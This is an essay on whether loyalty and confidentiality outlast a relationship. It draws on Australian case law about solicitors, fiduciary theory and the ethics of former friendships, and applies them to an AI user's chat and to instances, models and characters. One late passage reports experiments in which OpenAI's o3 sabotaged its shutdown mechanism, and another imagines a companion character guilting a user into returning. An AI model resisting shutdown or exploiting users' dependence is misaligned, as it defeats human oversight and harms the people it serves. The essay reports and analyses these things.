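Most lawyers who oppose a former client in the same matter also know the client's secrets, so courts seldom have to decide whether loyalty matters by itself. The Federal Court of Australia had to decide this in *Dealer Support Services Pty Ltd v Motor Trades Association of Australia Ltd* (2014). A law firm had registered a trade mark for the association in 2007 and later became part of HWL Ebsworth, a national firm with 184 partners. HWL Ebsworth then represented Dealer Support in a suit against the association over who owned that trade mark.

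The association had paid for the registration, and its main complaint was that the firm was now attacking it. The association did not claim that anyone might misuse its secrets. The lawyers on the new case had never worked for it, and the old file had gone to its new solicitors.

Justice Beach agreed that the two matters overlapped but refused the injunction. He found little support for Brooking's duty in the earlier cases and thought "loyalty" too vague to guide a solicitor. Courts could already protect confidential information, and could restrain lawyers, as officers of the court, when the proper administration of justice required it. If neither reason applied, he saw no real harm to prevent. Even if there had been a breach of loyalty, he would have refused the injunction because the breach would have been "desiccated".

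Beach did accept that some changes of side are disloyal. In an English case of 1815, a solicitor for Lord Clinton left him during a dispute over landed estates and went to work for his opponent, Earl Cholmondeley. The court would not allow it. Beach thought the solicitor was disloyal because he abandoned a client who still wanted him. A solicitor who finishes the work and accepts an opposing client five years later has not abandoned the first client, who never paid for a promise not to work for opponents later.

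Beach's position is more common outside Victoria. New South Wales courts have generally followed *Bolkiah*, and Federal Court decisions are divided. Victorian judges have continued to cite *Spincode* with approval. In *Sent v John Fairfax*, Justice Nettle favoured Brooking's analysis and barred a lawyer from acting against a former client about 14 years after the retainer ended. According to Beach, though, the Victorian cases either were decided on other grounds or applied the duty when nobody had contested it, so they are weaker evidence that the idea is sound than that judges find it appealing. Zhou, on the other hand, complains that judges who prefer *Bolkiah*, apart from Beach, have seldom answered Brooking's reasoning. As of 2024, the High Court of Australia had not settled the matter.

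### Three theories of when loyalty ends

The disagreement is partly about what fiduciary duties are for. Zhou compares the theories of three Australian legal scholars, James Edelman, Matthew Conaglen and the late Paul Finn, who would end the duty at different points.

Edelman argues that fiduciary duties come from an undertaking, which a court identifies from what a person said and did rather than from private intentions. The undertaking need not be a contract, but it must be made in circumstances, such as trust or vulnerability, that lead the other person to expect loyalty. The duty lasts as long as the undertaking does. If a solicitor undertook nothing beyond the retainer, the solicitor's conduct after it ends, "however objectionable, is not disloyal".

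A fiduciary undertaking may continue after the formal engagement ends. In *Longstaff v Birtles*, solicitors advised a couple on buying a pub. After the purchase fell through, the solicitors suggested that the couple invest in a partnership in which the solicitors had an interest. The retainer had lapsed, but the English Court of Appeal found a breach of fiduciary duty because the relationship of trust and confidence had continued. Edelman reconciles this with *Bolkiah* by saying that a new relationship, without a contract, can arise after the old one ends. *Longstaff* is therefore weak support for duties that outlast a relationship, since the couple were still relying on the solicitors at the time of the proposal.

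Conaglen argues that the special rules against conflicts of interest and unauthorised profits remove temptations that might lead a fiduciary to perform ordinary duties badly, such as the duty to give competent advice. Once the work is over, there is no performance left to protect, so loyalty ends. Conaglen makes one exception, for a fiduciary who resigns to escape the rules, because otherwise anyone could avoid them by resigning just before a betrayal.

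Company directors are the usual example of loyalty outlasting the relationship. In *Canadian Aero Service v O'Malley*, two senior officers of a surveying company had been pursuing a government-backed mapping contract in Guyana. They resigned and set up their own company, which won the contract. The Supreme Court of Canada held them liable. Courts following this approach ask whether the company had a "maturing business opportunity" and whether a wish to take it prompted or influenced the resignation. They do not impose liability merely for leaving to compete for new business.

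The legal scholar Pearlie Koh, whose work Zhou cites, would keep such liability narrow. Under her test, former directors are liable only if their conduct as a whole would have been disloyal had they not resigned. This stops directors from resigning to escape their duties, but doesn't make every former director a fiduciary for life. A wider duty would be hard on people who have only one trade, since a director who has spent twenty years in surveying will naturally look for work there.

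In Britain, under section 170(2) of the Companies Act 2006, former directors must still avoid conflicts of interest when exploiting any property, information or opportunity they learned of while in office. They also remain answerable for benefits from third parties in connection with what they did before leaving. The section does not mention why the director left, although English courts still pay close attention to motive. The conflict duty covers only things the director came across in the job, so a director who later finds an opportunity independently is free to take it.

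That limit fits Finn's theory better than Conaglen's. In a 2014 article, Finn argued that fiduciary liability for conflicts of interest ends with the relationship, while liability for misuse lasts as long as there is "potential for misuse of fiduciary position or knowledge or opportunity" gained from it. In *Chan v Zacharia*, two doctors had dissolved their partnership but not finished winding it up when one of them obtained a new lease of the surgery. The High Court of Australia ruled that he had to hold the lease for the former partnership because he had gained it through his position as a partner. In a much older English case, *Carter v Palmer*, a barrister bought debts secured on a former client's estate for less than they were worth. He could not enforce them because he had learned all about them while managing the client's affairs.

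Zhou uses Finn's theory to defend *Spincode*. Besides identifiable secrets, lawyers who work on a matter learn how the client reacts to pressure and what kind of settlement the client would accept, and they may later use this knowledge without noticing. A court cannot inspect a lawyer's memory, so Zhou argues that it should presume misuse whenever the lawyer opposes the former client in the same matter. This goes further than Finn, who never specified how far liability for misuse extends. Beach, who read Finn's work closely, found that he generally treated disputes with former clients as problems of confidential information.

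### What the theories imply for Mara

We can compare the theories by assuming that someone behind Mara's session stood in the same position towards her as a solicitor does towards a client. Whether the provider ever gave the necessary undertaking is a separate question.

The request from Mara's partner is the clearest test of *Spincode*. The partner wants to get out of the contract that the AI drafted for Mara, so the matter is the same and their interests are directly opposed. If both instances count as one adviser, Brooking's rule forbids the second instance from helping, even though it knows nothing about Mara's diagnosis or her plan to leave.

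On Edelman's theory, the answer depends on what the service undertook. An offer to help draft a contract was probably fulfilled when Mara copied the draft. But if she had returned every week for advice about the firm, and the service had presented itself as her continuing adviser, she would be more like the couple in *Longstaff*, and closing the window on a particular evening would matter little.

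Conaglen would also probably allow the help, since the drafting is finished and nobody abandoned Mara to assist her partner. Saved chats make this theory awkward to apply. If Mara reopened hers and asked for changes to the notice period, there would again be work to do, and a duty of loyalty to protect it. The duty would then start and stop with each request, and the provider could help her partner against her in between. A court would more likely treat the whole project as one engagement, as it would if a client phoned a solicitor several times about the same contract. But someone would then have to decide when the project is over, even though either side can resume it at any moment.

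Finn's theory applies differently to the instance and the provider. The instance that helps the partner has gained nothing from Mara's session that it could misuse. Zhou's presumption is also harder to justify here than with a human lawyer, because engineers can check what text the software loaded into a session, but nobody can list what a solicitor half remembers. That check would miss anything the model had learned from training on Mara's chat.

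The provider still has the log and could misuse it, so on Finn's theory its duty would last as long as it kept the log. Deleting every copy would remove this reason for the duty. A solicitor could not remove it by shredding the file, because the solicitor would still remember what the client had said.

The theories differ again if the provider uses Mara's chat to choose advertisements for her. Under *Bolkiah*, she could complain that the provider had misused confidential information. Conaglen's theory would add nothing to that complaint once the work was over, and Edelman's would add something only if the provider's undertaking still applied. Under Finn's theory, she could demand the profit the provider had made from knowledge it gained as her adviser, even if the advertisement did her no harm. Surviving loyalty would make the most practical difference to her here, because a provider can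 profit from millions of old conversations without revealing any of them, and few users could prove a loss.

None of the theories helps Mara much if the buyout clause turns out to contain a mistake. Australian courts treat fiduciary duties as prohibitions, and even Brooking agreed that active duties end with the retainer. She could expect a warning only if the provider had promised one or some other part of the law required it.

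Finn's theory seems the most convincing of the three for a company that keeps records, because it ties the duty to something the company still has and could exploit. Under Conaglen's theory, the duty ends when the work ends, even if the company's power over the user has hardly changed. But Finn's theory does little to support the complaint about the partner, which doesn't involve the use of anything gained from Mara.

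### Freedom to serve other people

The strongest objection to surviving loyalty is that people must be able to finish one job and start another. Beach pointed out that law firms merge, lawyers change firms and clients shop around. He asked whether all the lawyers in a firm of a hundred would inherit the duty if a two-partner firm that owed loyalty to an old client joined them. He thought any such duty would bind only the individual solicitors and the firm as it was at the time. A wider duty would also limit new clients' choice of lawyer, a concern that restricts the American rule too. The concern is even greater for a service with hundreds of millions of users if each of them could veto whom it helps.

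Defenders of *Spincode* reply that the duty covers only the same matter or one closely related to it. *Law Institute Journal tallies the score on Spincode* (2006), a post on an Australian legal blog, suggests that critics take "duty of loyalty" to mean a ban on ever opposing a former client. *Waiviata* shows how narrow the duty is. A publishing company was suing three former employees. A partner at their law firm had once helped prepare their employment agreements for the company's group, and had advised the group on many other subjects. The court still found the lawsuit was not closely related to any of that work, and let the firm continue.

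The former client can also give informed consent. Zhou offers this as an answer to Beach's example of the client who has hired someone else five years later, but a client who hires a new solicitor has not thereby agreed that the old one may join the other side. Limiting the duty to one matter is a better answer, because it leaves the solicitor free to take nearly all new work, including work against the former client. It rules out only work that would undo what the client paid for. Mara's provider could likewise help her partner with a tax return, or even with a separate claim against her, without breaching a duty about this contract.

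This reply shows that a duty of loyalty would be bearable, but not that anyone needs it. Beach and other judges doubted that a lawyer could ever wrong a former client in the same matter without endangering confidential information or public trust in the courts. Mara's case may be such a wrong, since her partner's instance has none of her information and an AI provider is not an officer of the court. KPMG was not an officer of the court either, and Beach thought this might explain why the Lords had not considered public trust as a ground. Those who believe that a duty of loyalty survives still need to explain what is bad about changing sides when no secret is at risk.

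## Why would anyone owe anything once a relationship is over?

Professional rules cannot explain what former friends owe each other, because friendship involves no retainer or licence. Yet most people would think badly of someone who repeated an old friend's confession because the two no longer spoke. If they are right, a duty can outlast a relationship even when the law does not enforce it. The reasons for that duty might also apply to Mara, and they might explain what is wrong with changing sides when no secret is at risk.

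### Former friends and their secrets

Immanuel Kant writes in his *Anthropology* that a person of character keeps legitimate promises. For Kant, this includes honouring the memory of a broken friendship and "not abusing later on the former confidence and candor of the other person" (quoted in Albrecht, 2023, *Rules of disengagement*).

Kant's *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive in his students' notes, add that we must "reverence the old friendship" even if the friend becomes an enemy. Speaking ill of a former friend shows ingratitude. It is also imprudent, because listeners will wonder whether they would be treated the same way. Kant knew that people often fail in this duty, and he advised against telling even a good friend every secret, since the friend might turn hostile or let something slip. He warned that a hot-headed friend might send us to the gallows in a passion and beg our pardon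 after cooling down.

*Elements of moral philosophy*, an old textbook, says that friends who cannot be reconciled must still keep each other's confidences. The only exception is self-defence, when one friend has already broken the confidence and used it to attack the other's conduct or character.

The duty to provide company and help can end with the relationship. Albrecht mentions the writer Lauren Mechling, whose close friend vanished after an ordinary phone call. Ten years later, Mechling thought that no longer being in the mood "should have been reason enough". Someone could agree that the friend owed no explanation and still think it would have been wrong for her to pass on what Mechling had told her. The philosopher Simon Keller, quoted in the blog post *New Issue of Dao, and Article Discussion*, points out that "we've taken different paths" is no excuse for failing to look after your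 parents. It can be a good excuse for no longer looking after a friend. Under the rules for lawyers, too, a lawyer stops serving a former client but must still keep their secrets, so the rules may have formalised something people already believed.

The philosopher Annette Baier's 1989 essay "Trusting Ex-Intimates" offers an explanation. As Albrecht summarises it, intimates entrust each other with things that matter to them, and this trusteeship may continue after the intimacy ends. Baier wrote that "trust must last longer than love" when we have to leave something we value in the loved person's power indefinitely. In an earlier essay, *Trust and Antitrust*, she observed that we cannot personally guard everything we care about. Nobody can watch a stamp collection all the time or take a rubber tree on their travels, so we leave such things with other people. A former friend can return the stamps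 but will still know any secrets we told them.

Albrecht also cites Nicholas Dixon and Mary Healy, who speak of "residual duties" between former friends. But she notes that Kant can explain much of this by the respect he thinks we owe every person, without supposing that anything of the friendship survives. Her own account concerns close friends who not only exchange secrets but also have standing to interpret each other's actions and feelings, and so partly shape who the other becomes. What they may expect of each other afterwards depends on whether the friendship faded, became damaging without anyone behaving viciously, or broke down because someone did.

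### What a break-up cancels

In *Breaking Up and the Value of Commitment*, Healey (2023) imagines Jamie telling Fred, her partner of fifteen years, that she wants to break up. Healey argues that she is using a normative power, an ability to change what people owe each other by communicating an intention to change it. Patients use such a power when they sign a consent form. Merely announcing a change of plan does not change what you owe. If you promised to collect someone from the airport and then say you no longer intend to go, you still owe them the lift.

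Jamie's power has limits. Suppose Fred falls seriously ill soon afterwards and cannot contact his family or employer from hospital. Healey thinks Jamie has a stronger reason to help him than a stranger would. She would have the same reason even if Fred had welcomed the break-up, so it is not just compensation for hurting him.

According to Healey, a break-up immediately cancels some duties, such as buying a birthday present, along with the reasons to keep the relationship going. A duty of care continues for a while, often in a weaker form. Both partners also acquire a new duty to disentangle their lives, for example by moving out or by no longer leaning on each other for emotional support. The partner who leaves cannot cancel every duty at once, partly because if either partner could drop the relationship and all its duties at will, it would never have been fully committed. Announcing that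 the relationship is over also doesn't usually cancel a duty to reciprocate what the other has done.

Betzler (2022) argues in *The Right to Associational Freedom and the Scope of Relationship-Dependent Duties* that a partner who leaves has power over the other, who has come to depend on them for love, company and recognition that nobody else can quickly supply. The one who leaves must therefore make sure that this power isn't exploited. Betzler concludes that the remaining partner can expect timely notice, a say, a second chance for the relationship and honesty. None of this obliges anyone to stay for good, even with a partner who is contemplating suicide. But someone whose partner is about to have cancer surgery may have to put off leaving and help during the treatment, especially if nobody else can.

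The duties Healey and Betzler describe fade as the former couple build separate lives, but the duty to keep a secret does not seem to fade in the same way. Few people would say that Jamie may publish Fred's confessions once both have remarried. This suggests that this duty has some basis other than the value of the relationship in which someone told the secret.

### Did anyone promise Mara anything?

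Philosophers disagree about where special duties come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voluntarists think we acquire them only through voluntary acts, since it seems unfair for a relationship alone to burden us. Their opponents reply that we have duties to parents and fellow citizens, whom we never chose. An AI's duties to a former user could come from a promise, the vulnerability that comes with disclosure, the value of the past relationship, gratitude, or a shared history.

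Mara's case is hard for any of them. She had only one conversation, which she remembers and the instance does not. She may also have felt understood by something that had no feelings. Whether anything on the AI's side can have a duty is a separate problem, so we assume for now that something can.

None of the three difficulties is much of a problem for a promise. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Healey quotes, says that a friendship has to "grow, develop, and cement over time", but a promise takes only a moment. A neighbour who promises to water your garden owes you that even if they don't like you. If they forget, they may have an excuse, but they are not released from the promise.

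A promise is harder to find in Mara's conversation. Her assistant never said it would keep her plans to itself, and the provider may reserve the right in its terms to use her chat in several ways. A voluntarist could look for a tacit promise instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons held that silence counts as consent only if the person knows the situation calls for consent, it is clear what would count as giving it and when, and the person can refuse without great hardship. Critics argue that modern states don't meet these conditions when they claim that their citizens have tacitly consented to obey.

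A chatbot provider is better placed to meet them than an ordinary citizen. It can easily put a plain warning beside the text box, so leaving the warning out could count as accepting users' confidences. Even then, the promise would be limited. By offering an inviting text box, the company might imply that it will not pass Mara's diagnosis around, but hardly that it will never help anyone against her.

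### The power that comes with a secret

Some philosophers trace special duties to a general duty to protect people who are vulnerable to us. Mara became vulnerable as soon as she typed one sentence saying that she was ill and planned to leave the firm. Her partner could use that information to harm her whether or not the AI cared about her.

Memory matters more here than it does for a promise. A friend who has completely forgotten your secret can no longer betray it, but if they wrote it in a diary, they still have power over you. Mara's situation is like the one with the diary because the provider keeps a log, so a duty that comes from this power would last as long as the log does, as it would on Finn's theory.

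The provider has a special duty to Mara because it invited her to put herself in its power, and she did. Her vulnerability alone would not make the duty special, since a stranger who found her log on a train could hurt her just as badly. Baier describes trust as accepting that someone could harm you, while being confident that they have enough good will toward you not to. This is more than reliance, because a friend can let us down in a way that a broken lock we relied on cannot.

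If an AI has no will, good or bad, then Mara can rely on it but not trust it in Baier's sense. She would have to trust the people who run the service, and she may never have thought about them. Her claim may still hold, because someone who posts a sealed letter trusts postal workers she has never met not to open it.

Entrusted vulnerability therefore supports a duty not to reveal what Mara disclosed or use it against her. It does not support her complaint that the AI is now helping her partner, because she never gave the instance that looks for weak clauses in the contract any power over her.

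### Was the relationship worth anything?

Samuel Scheffler argues that duties can come from a relationship without any promise. He says that if we have good reason to value a relationship for its own sake, we have good reason to see it as a source of obligations, because seeing it that way is part of valuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample. Suppose your neighbours start a reading group and declare everyone on your side of town a member. The group does some good and you would benefit from joining, but you break no obligation by staying home.

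The idea works better for friendship, though philosophers disagree about whether our duties to friends come from the friendship or from the friend. Arrell (2014), in *The Source and Robustness of Duties of Friendship*, defends the first view. He argues that our duties should survive a change in a friend only if the friendship is still valuable for some further reason, such as the good it does us. We would still have duties to a friend who lost their looks, but not to one who became monstrously cruel. By this test alone, we owe former friends little, because there is no longer a friendship to be valuable. Betzler avoids this problem by requiring only that the partners once had reason to value what they shared.

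Mara has a weak claim on either version. Betzler's argument covers long-term relationships that began with the hope of permanence, and she explicitly leaves out those likely to be short, such as a romance during a year abroad. One evening of contract drafting falls far short of that. The duties she describes also require both partners to have once recognised reasons to value the relationship, and if the AI recognised none, Mara's relationship with it was more like the one she has with her bank.

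Mara's feelings do not change this. Albrecht notes that Aristotle compared a person who befriends us under false pretences to one who pays us in counterfeit money. We may justly be indignant at both, but our indignation does not make the money genuine. If the service led Mara to believe that it cared about her, she can complain of deception. If it never pretended to care, her feeling of being understood, however real, does not give anyone the duties of a friend.

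### Gratitude and old times' sake

*Old Times' Sake as a Moral Category* (Benziman, 2020) describes two men who were close in their twenties, when they were deciding whom to marry and what work to do. They drifted apart without a quarrel. Years later, one hears that the other, Pete, is dying, and feels that he ought to visit. Benziman thinks the friend has a moral reason to go, because the friendship helped form the person he became, and caring about Pete is partly caring about his own past. Pete may not expect the visit and might even find it intrusive. A bitter quarrel could outweigh the reason to go.

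Jeffrie Murphy suggested that we might forgive people for old times' sake, but Norvin Richards complained that Murphy had hardly explained why. Benziman's answer has the advantage of not requiring friendship, since former colleagues and neighbours can shape us too. This might seem to help an AI's former users.

But Benziman's reason applies only to someone who can look back and see the other person's part in their own life. The instance can't do that, though Mara can. If the provider trained a later model on her chat, her words would shape that model more literally than Pete shaped his friend. But the effect would be tiny, and it is doubtful that the model would have a past to care about.

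Gratitude mostly can't explain why the assistant would owe Mara anything, because the assistant helped her, so if anyone should be grateful, she should. The provider has also gained from her subscription and perhaps from her data. If it used the data without properly asking, she could complain that the exchange was unfair. Paying her might settle that complaint, but a friend who paid her would not normally be entitled to repeat her secrets.

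### Are special duties needed at all?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, might make this search unnecessary. She argues that each social setting has norms about how information should travel. These norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer. Telling the employer would violate the patient's privacy even if no one had promised secrecy.

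On this view, the norms of the setting in which Mara disclosed her diagnosis apply to anyone who has that information. She mentioned it to get a contract drafted, so neither the provider, a reviewer, a hacker nor the stranger on the train may pass it to her partner, even if they never cared about Mara or met her. The norms still apply after the session ends, for as long as anyone has the information.

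This is a strong argument for secrecy, but it depends on identifying the right norms, and conversations with AI are too new to have settled ones. Drafting a contract with an assistant resembles consulting a lawyer, searching the web and writing in a notebook, which all have very different rules. Nissenbaum would compare the new practice with established ones like these and ask which flows of information serve the purposes of the setting. In Mara's case, the closest comparison is probably a lawyer's office. But information stays secret there largely because lawyers owe their clients secrecy, so the argument relies on a norm from a practice that already includes a special duty.

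The theory also leaves out part of Mara's complaint. Suppose the stranger on the train and the provider each tell her partner about the diagnosis. Both break the same norm and cause the same harm, but she can say "I told you that in confidence" only to the provider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two examples. Anyone who sees poison go into your drink has a duty to warn you, but only someone who promised to remind you that you gave up alcohol for Lent has a duty to remind you. Contextual integrity gives everyone who holds Mara's information a duty like the one to warn about the poison, but her complaint against the provider is closer to one about a broken promise.

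Betrayal may be too strong a word for this complaint. In *On Betrayal*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit treats betrayal as something that undermines "thick" relations, of which family and friendship are the main examples. Mara's drafting session created no such relation. But Edward Rife had consulted Christopher Cicero for only an hour and a half, and he still had a complaint against him that he would not have had against a stranger who leaked the same facts.

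The special duty also has practical consequences. Kant held that a trusted friend may not share a secret, even with someone the friend considers reliable, without explicit permission from the person who confided it. The norms of a setting, however, can change without that person's permission. If most services began to choose advertisements from old chats, users might come to see this as normal, although Nissenbaum's theory would still let critics ask whether it served the setting's purposes. A confidant also has to do more than a stranger, such as keeping the record safe and telling Mara if it leaks.

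### Why loyalty is harder to justify

Confidentiality therefore has several independent justifications. Even if Mara can't prove there was a promise or a relationship, she can appeal to the trust she placed in the service or to the norms that bind everyone who holds her information.

Loyalty, unlike secrecy, does not build on a duty we owe everyone. Some philosophers suggest that friendship strengthens reasons we already have towards everyone. This fits secrecy well, since everyone has some reason not to spread Mara's diagnosis, and her confiding it strengthens that reason. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a general reason to be loyal to everyone is implausible, so there is nothing for friendship to strengthen. Contextual integrity does not explain loyalty here either, because Mara's partner already has the contract and the second instance reveals nothing new about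 her.

The assistant would owe Mara a duty not to help the partner only if it had undertaken to take her side or had a relationship with her that justified favouring her. This may answer Justice Beach's doubts about changing sides. A solicitor who has fought for someone through years of litigation may have become that person's ally, and joining the opponent would then be wrong even if the solicitor revealed no secrets. The case for such a duty is much weaker for an assistant that drafted one contract at Mara's request.

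If this is right, a long relationship with an AI companion should strengthen the case for loyalty more than the case for secrecy. Suppose Owen has talked to the same companion character every night for two years. It has notes about his divorce, has often told him what sort of man he is, and has said many times that it will always be there for him.

Owen has disclosed far more than Mara, so a leak could hurt him more. But they have the same kind of claim to secrecy, and her diagnosis deserves as much protection as anything he said.

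Owen's claim to loyalty is better than hers in some ways. Some voluntarists think that a commitment can build up through a series of acts, none of which would be binding alone, and two years of assurances might amount to one. The character has also influenced how Owen understands himself, which is something like the power that Albrecht finds in close friendship. In Benziman's terms, the character is part of his biography. It is much less clear that he is part of anyone else's, since notes that software loads into a session are not obviously anyone's memories. And if the character never cared about him, two years of feeling on his side did not make the relationship mutual.

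But one form of loyalty does not depend on whether the feeling was mutual. Suppose Owen cancels his subscription and the company has the character write that it is lonely without him, knowing this will bring him back. The company has revealed no secret, but it would wrong him even if nobody at the other end had ever felt anything. It would be exploiting a dependence it had encouraged, which is close to what Betzler forbids the departing partner to do. It would also obstruct the separation that Healey thinks both sides should help with.

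So only some duties of loyalty need a richer basis than secrecy does. A duty not to exploit someone's dependence requires only that the other party encouraged the dependence and can profit from it. But a duty to take Owen's side would require a real commitment to him or a relationship of real value, and it is uncertain whether he had either. Taking his side would include refusing to help his former wife in a dispute over their house, or continuing to look after his interests once he has left.

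The company might also end the relationship by closing the service. In one of Betzler's examples, a man may leave a partner who is emotionally dependent on him, but should first ask friends to step in. By analogy, the company would not have to run the character forever, but it should give Owen notice and help him find support elsewhere. Betzler allows the man to leave because nobody should have to stay in an intimate relationship against their will. A company that closes a product has only its costs at stake, so it has less excuse than he does for leaving abruptly.

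## Can the conversation, the model or the character go on owing something?

Christopher Cicero was a person, and when he emailed the football coach he still remembered what Edward Rife had told him. Nothing in Mara's AI service is obviously like that. Many people think only a person can owe anyone anything, so they would conclude that nothing in the service can.

### Can something owe a duty without being a person?

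The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people usually assume only persons can have duties, and often connect personhood with free will and conscious experience. Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) develops a version of this objection for language models, arguing that only an agent that can commit itself is morally responsible for anything. Someone who makes a promise understands it as their own, can tell later whether they kept it, and can stand by what they did or disown it. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and draws one from that distribution. Keshet argues that the output has meaning only for readers, so the model cannot commit itself, any more than a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is mistaken. On this view, if Mara's assistant had written "I'll keep this between us", those words alone would not have made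 it responsible for keeping her secret. Keshet would leave responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system.

Keshet moves quickly from how a model produces text to what it cannot do. Keshet describes training as learning to predict existing text, but developers also reward models for finishing tasks. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents trained this way have goals of their own, which don't exactly match the developer's or the user's. Still, pursuing a goal is different from regarding a promise as binding. Their argument concerns only behaviour and would hold even if nothing an AI wrote ever committed it to anything, so Keshet may be right about promises.

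Others avoid the question of what goes on inside a model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats accountability as a standing that people confer, rather than a capacity that a system has or lacks. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and assign as needed. One of their precedents is maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. The law allows this because the owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

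Some lawyers want to do something similar for AI. The law now imposes duties on persons, so a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties without being legal persons. They liken this change to the invention of corporate personhood. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that the law already recognises actors without full personhood, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

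People could therefore assign duties to an AI, but it is less clear that this would help Mara. Suing a ship makes sense when its owner is out of reach, but Mara knows which company runs her assistant. A ship also has a name, still exists after the voyage, and is worth something to a creditor. Leibo and colleagues likewise require that others be able to identify, communicate with and sanction whatever bears the duty. They discuss long-running agents that remember past interactions, and set aside the underlying models and one-off exchanges like Mara's.

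### Four conditions

Whatever owes Mara the duty must meet four conditions to protect her after her session. It must still exist. It must have access to what she said, since otherwise it has nothing to keep secret or reveal. It must have some control over what happens to that information. And someone must be able to hold it to account. A duty can exist without this last condition, as a friend may owe you secrecy on a desert island where no one could enforce it, but Mara would have no remedy if the duty were broken.

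| Candidate | Does it exist after the session? | Can it reach the information? | Can it control what happens to the information? | Can anyone hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | No, unless someone resumes the chat | Only while it runs | Only through what it writes or does during the session | No |
| Model | Yes | No, though a later model trained on the chat may retain traces | No | No, though the developer can retrain or withdraw it |
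| Character | Yes, while the developer maintains it | Only if software loads the chat or notes into a new session | Partly, through how new instances behave | No, though the developer can rewrite it |

### The instance

The instance took part in the conversation, so it seems the natural candidate to hold to any promise made there. But the instance is not a particular machine. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a provider may process one message of a chat in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and that each machine can handle many chats at once. Chalmers therefore identifies the user's interlocutor with a *thread*. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes a definition of a thread as a series of separate runs, each receiving the conversation so far from the one before.

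The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists even that long. On his view, one step of a conversation shares little with the next except the transcript and similar weights, so the lasting interlocutor is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a running model also stores intermediate results for every earlier word and draws on them for each new one. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to talk as if it were conscious, and altered the stored results for the model's own earlier words but not the text. When they asked the model who it was, it said it was a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original results, and a language model ten times out of ten with the altered ones. So the stored results, as well as the transcript, connect the parts of a running conversation.

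The instance stops running once Mara stops typing, and only the saved text of the thread remains. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* presents Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and persists although no single computer contains it. But a cart persists only because Amazon keeps the data, and Mara's thread likewise depends on the provider's log. If she has the provider delete her chat, which is probably the best way to protect her secrets, she also ends the thread that owed her secrecy.

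She could instead reopen the chat after the company has switched to a new model. Chalmers would say she was talking to the same interlocutor, while Beckmann and Butlin would say a new one had taken over. Either way, the saved text would show what the assistant had promised her. But the text helps only if she comes back, and her secrets need protection whether or not she does.

A finished instance cannot gossip, sell Mara's diagnosis or give evidence, so her secret is safe with it. But someone deserves credit for keeping a secret only if they could have told it, and the dangers to Mara all come from elsewhere, mainly from the company and its records. If the finished instance alone owed her secrecy, the company could expose her without breaching any duty. The ABA's 1969 code likewise did not rely on dead lawyers' silence to protect their clients.

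A better argument for the instance starts from what it does while running, because some of that outlasts it. An instance may write notes to memory, save files, send emails or brief other AI agents. A tenant who moves out and leaves the gas on does wrong that day, even if the explosion comes a week later. Similarly, an instance could fail Mara during the conversation by writing something that exposes her afterwards. For example, it could save a note in an account her partner can also open, saying that she wants a short notice period because she plans to leave. Or it could add a comment saying so to the draft she is about to send.

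If an instance can have duties at all, this one would be useful because it would require the instance to keep Mara's diagnosis out of notes that don't need it, tell other agents only what their task requires, and warn her when a request will leave a record that someone else can read. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests that an assistant could ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation, and notes that some users might want chats that disappear after a set time. If Mara's assistant had asked, she might have told it that she shared the account.

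This duty concerns what happens after the session, but it binds the instance during the session and ends when the instance does, so it is not a residual duty. It also doesn't cover the log, because the provider's software records the whole exchange regardless of what the instance puts in its notes.

Nobody can hold the instance to account even for what it did while it was running, because it is gone by the time the partner reads the note. The company could penalise later instances, but Arbel and colleagues explain why this might not deter misbehaviour. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. People blame Anna whichever twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so Betty has no reason to stop misbehaving.

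Some models may care more about their copies than Betty does about her sister. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-concern to copies. If so, a threat to future copies might influence a running instance, but it would not hold a finished instance responsible.

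### The model

The model outlasts Mara's session. It may even outlast its commercial life, since Anthropic has committed to preserving models' weights, as Arbel and colleagues mention. But it kept nothing Mara said, because her chat didn't change the weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, this is one of Chalmers's reasons for denying that the model is what users talk to. Another is that one model behaves too differently across conversations for any coherent description to fit all of its behaviour.

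People can have duties about information they have never seen. A neighbour who takes in Mara's post, for example, could open her letters but has a duty not to. The model cannot fetch her chat, because the company's software determines which text it processes, so a duty not to look would have no effect on it.

It is also unclear which model would owe the duty. Congdon points out that some services send different messages in a chat to different models, and that in principle software could switch models at every word. Two or three models might have drafted Mara's contract together.

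If the provider trains on Mara's chat, some of what she said may become retrievable, but only from the new model that training produces, not from the one she talked to. The new model would be like an outsider to whom a lawyer had shown a client's file, except that the outsider could see the file was confidential and keep quiet. The model would have no reliable way to tell that a sentence about a business partner's illness came from a private chat, and it could not remove the sentence from its own weights. The people who train the model can leave such chats out, strip identifying details and test the finished model for leaks, so a duty about training copies has to bind them if it is to protect Mara.

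### The character

The character is the most promising of the three candidates because a developer can give it values and train it to show them in every conversation. Anthropic, for example, bases its training on Claude's Constitution, a document that describes a character and a set of values.

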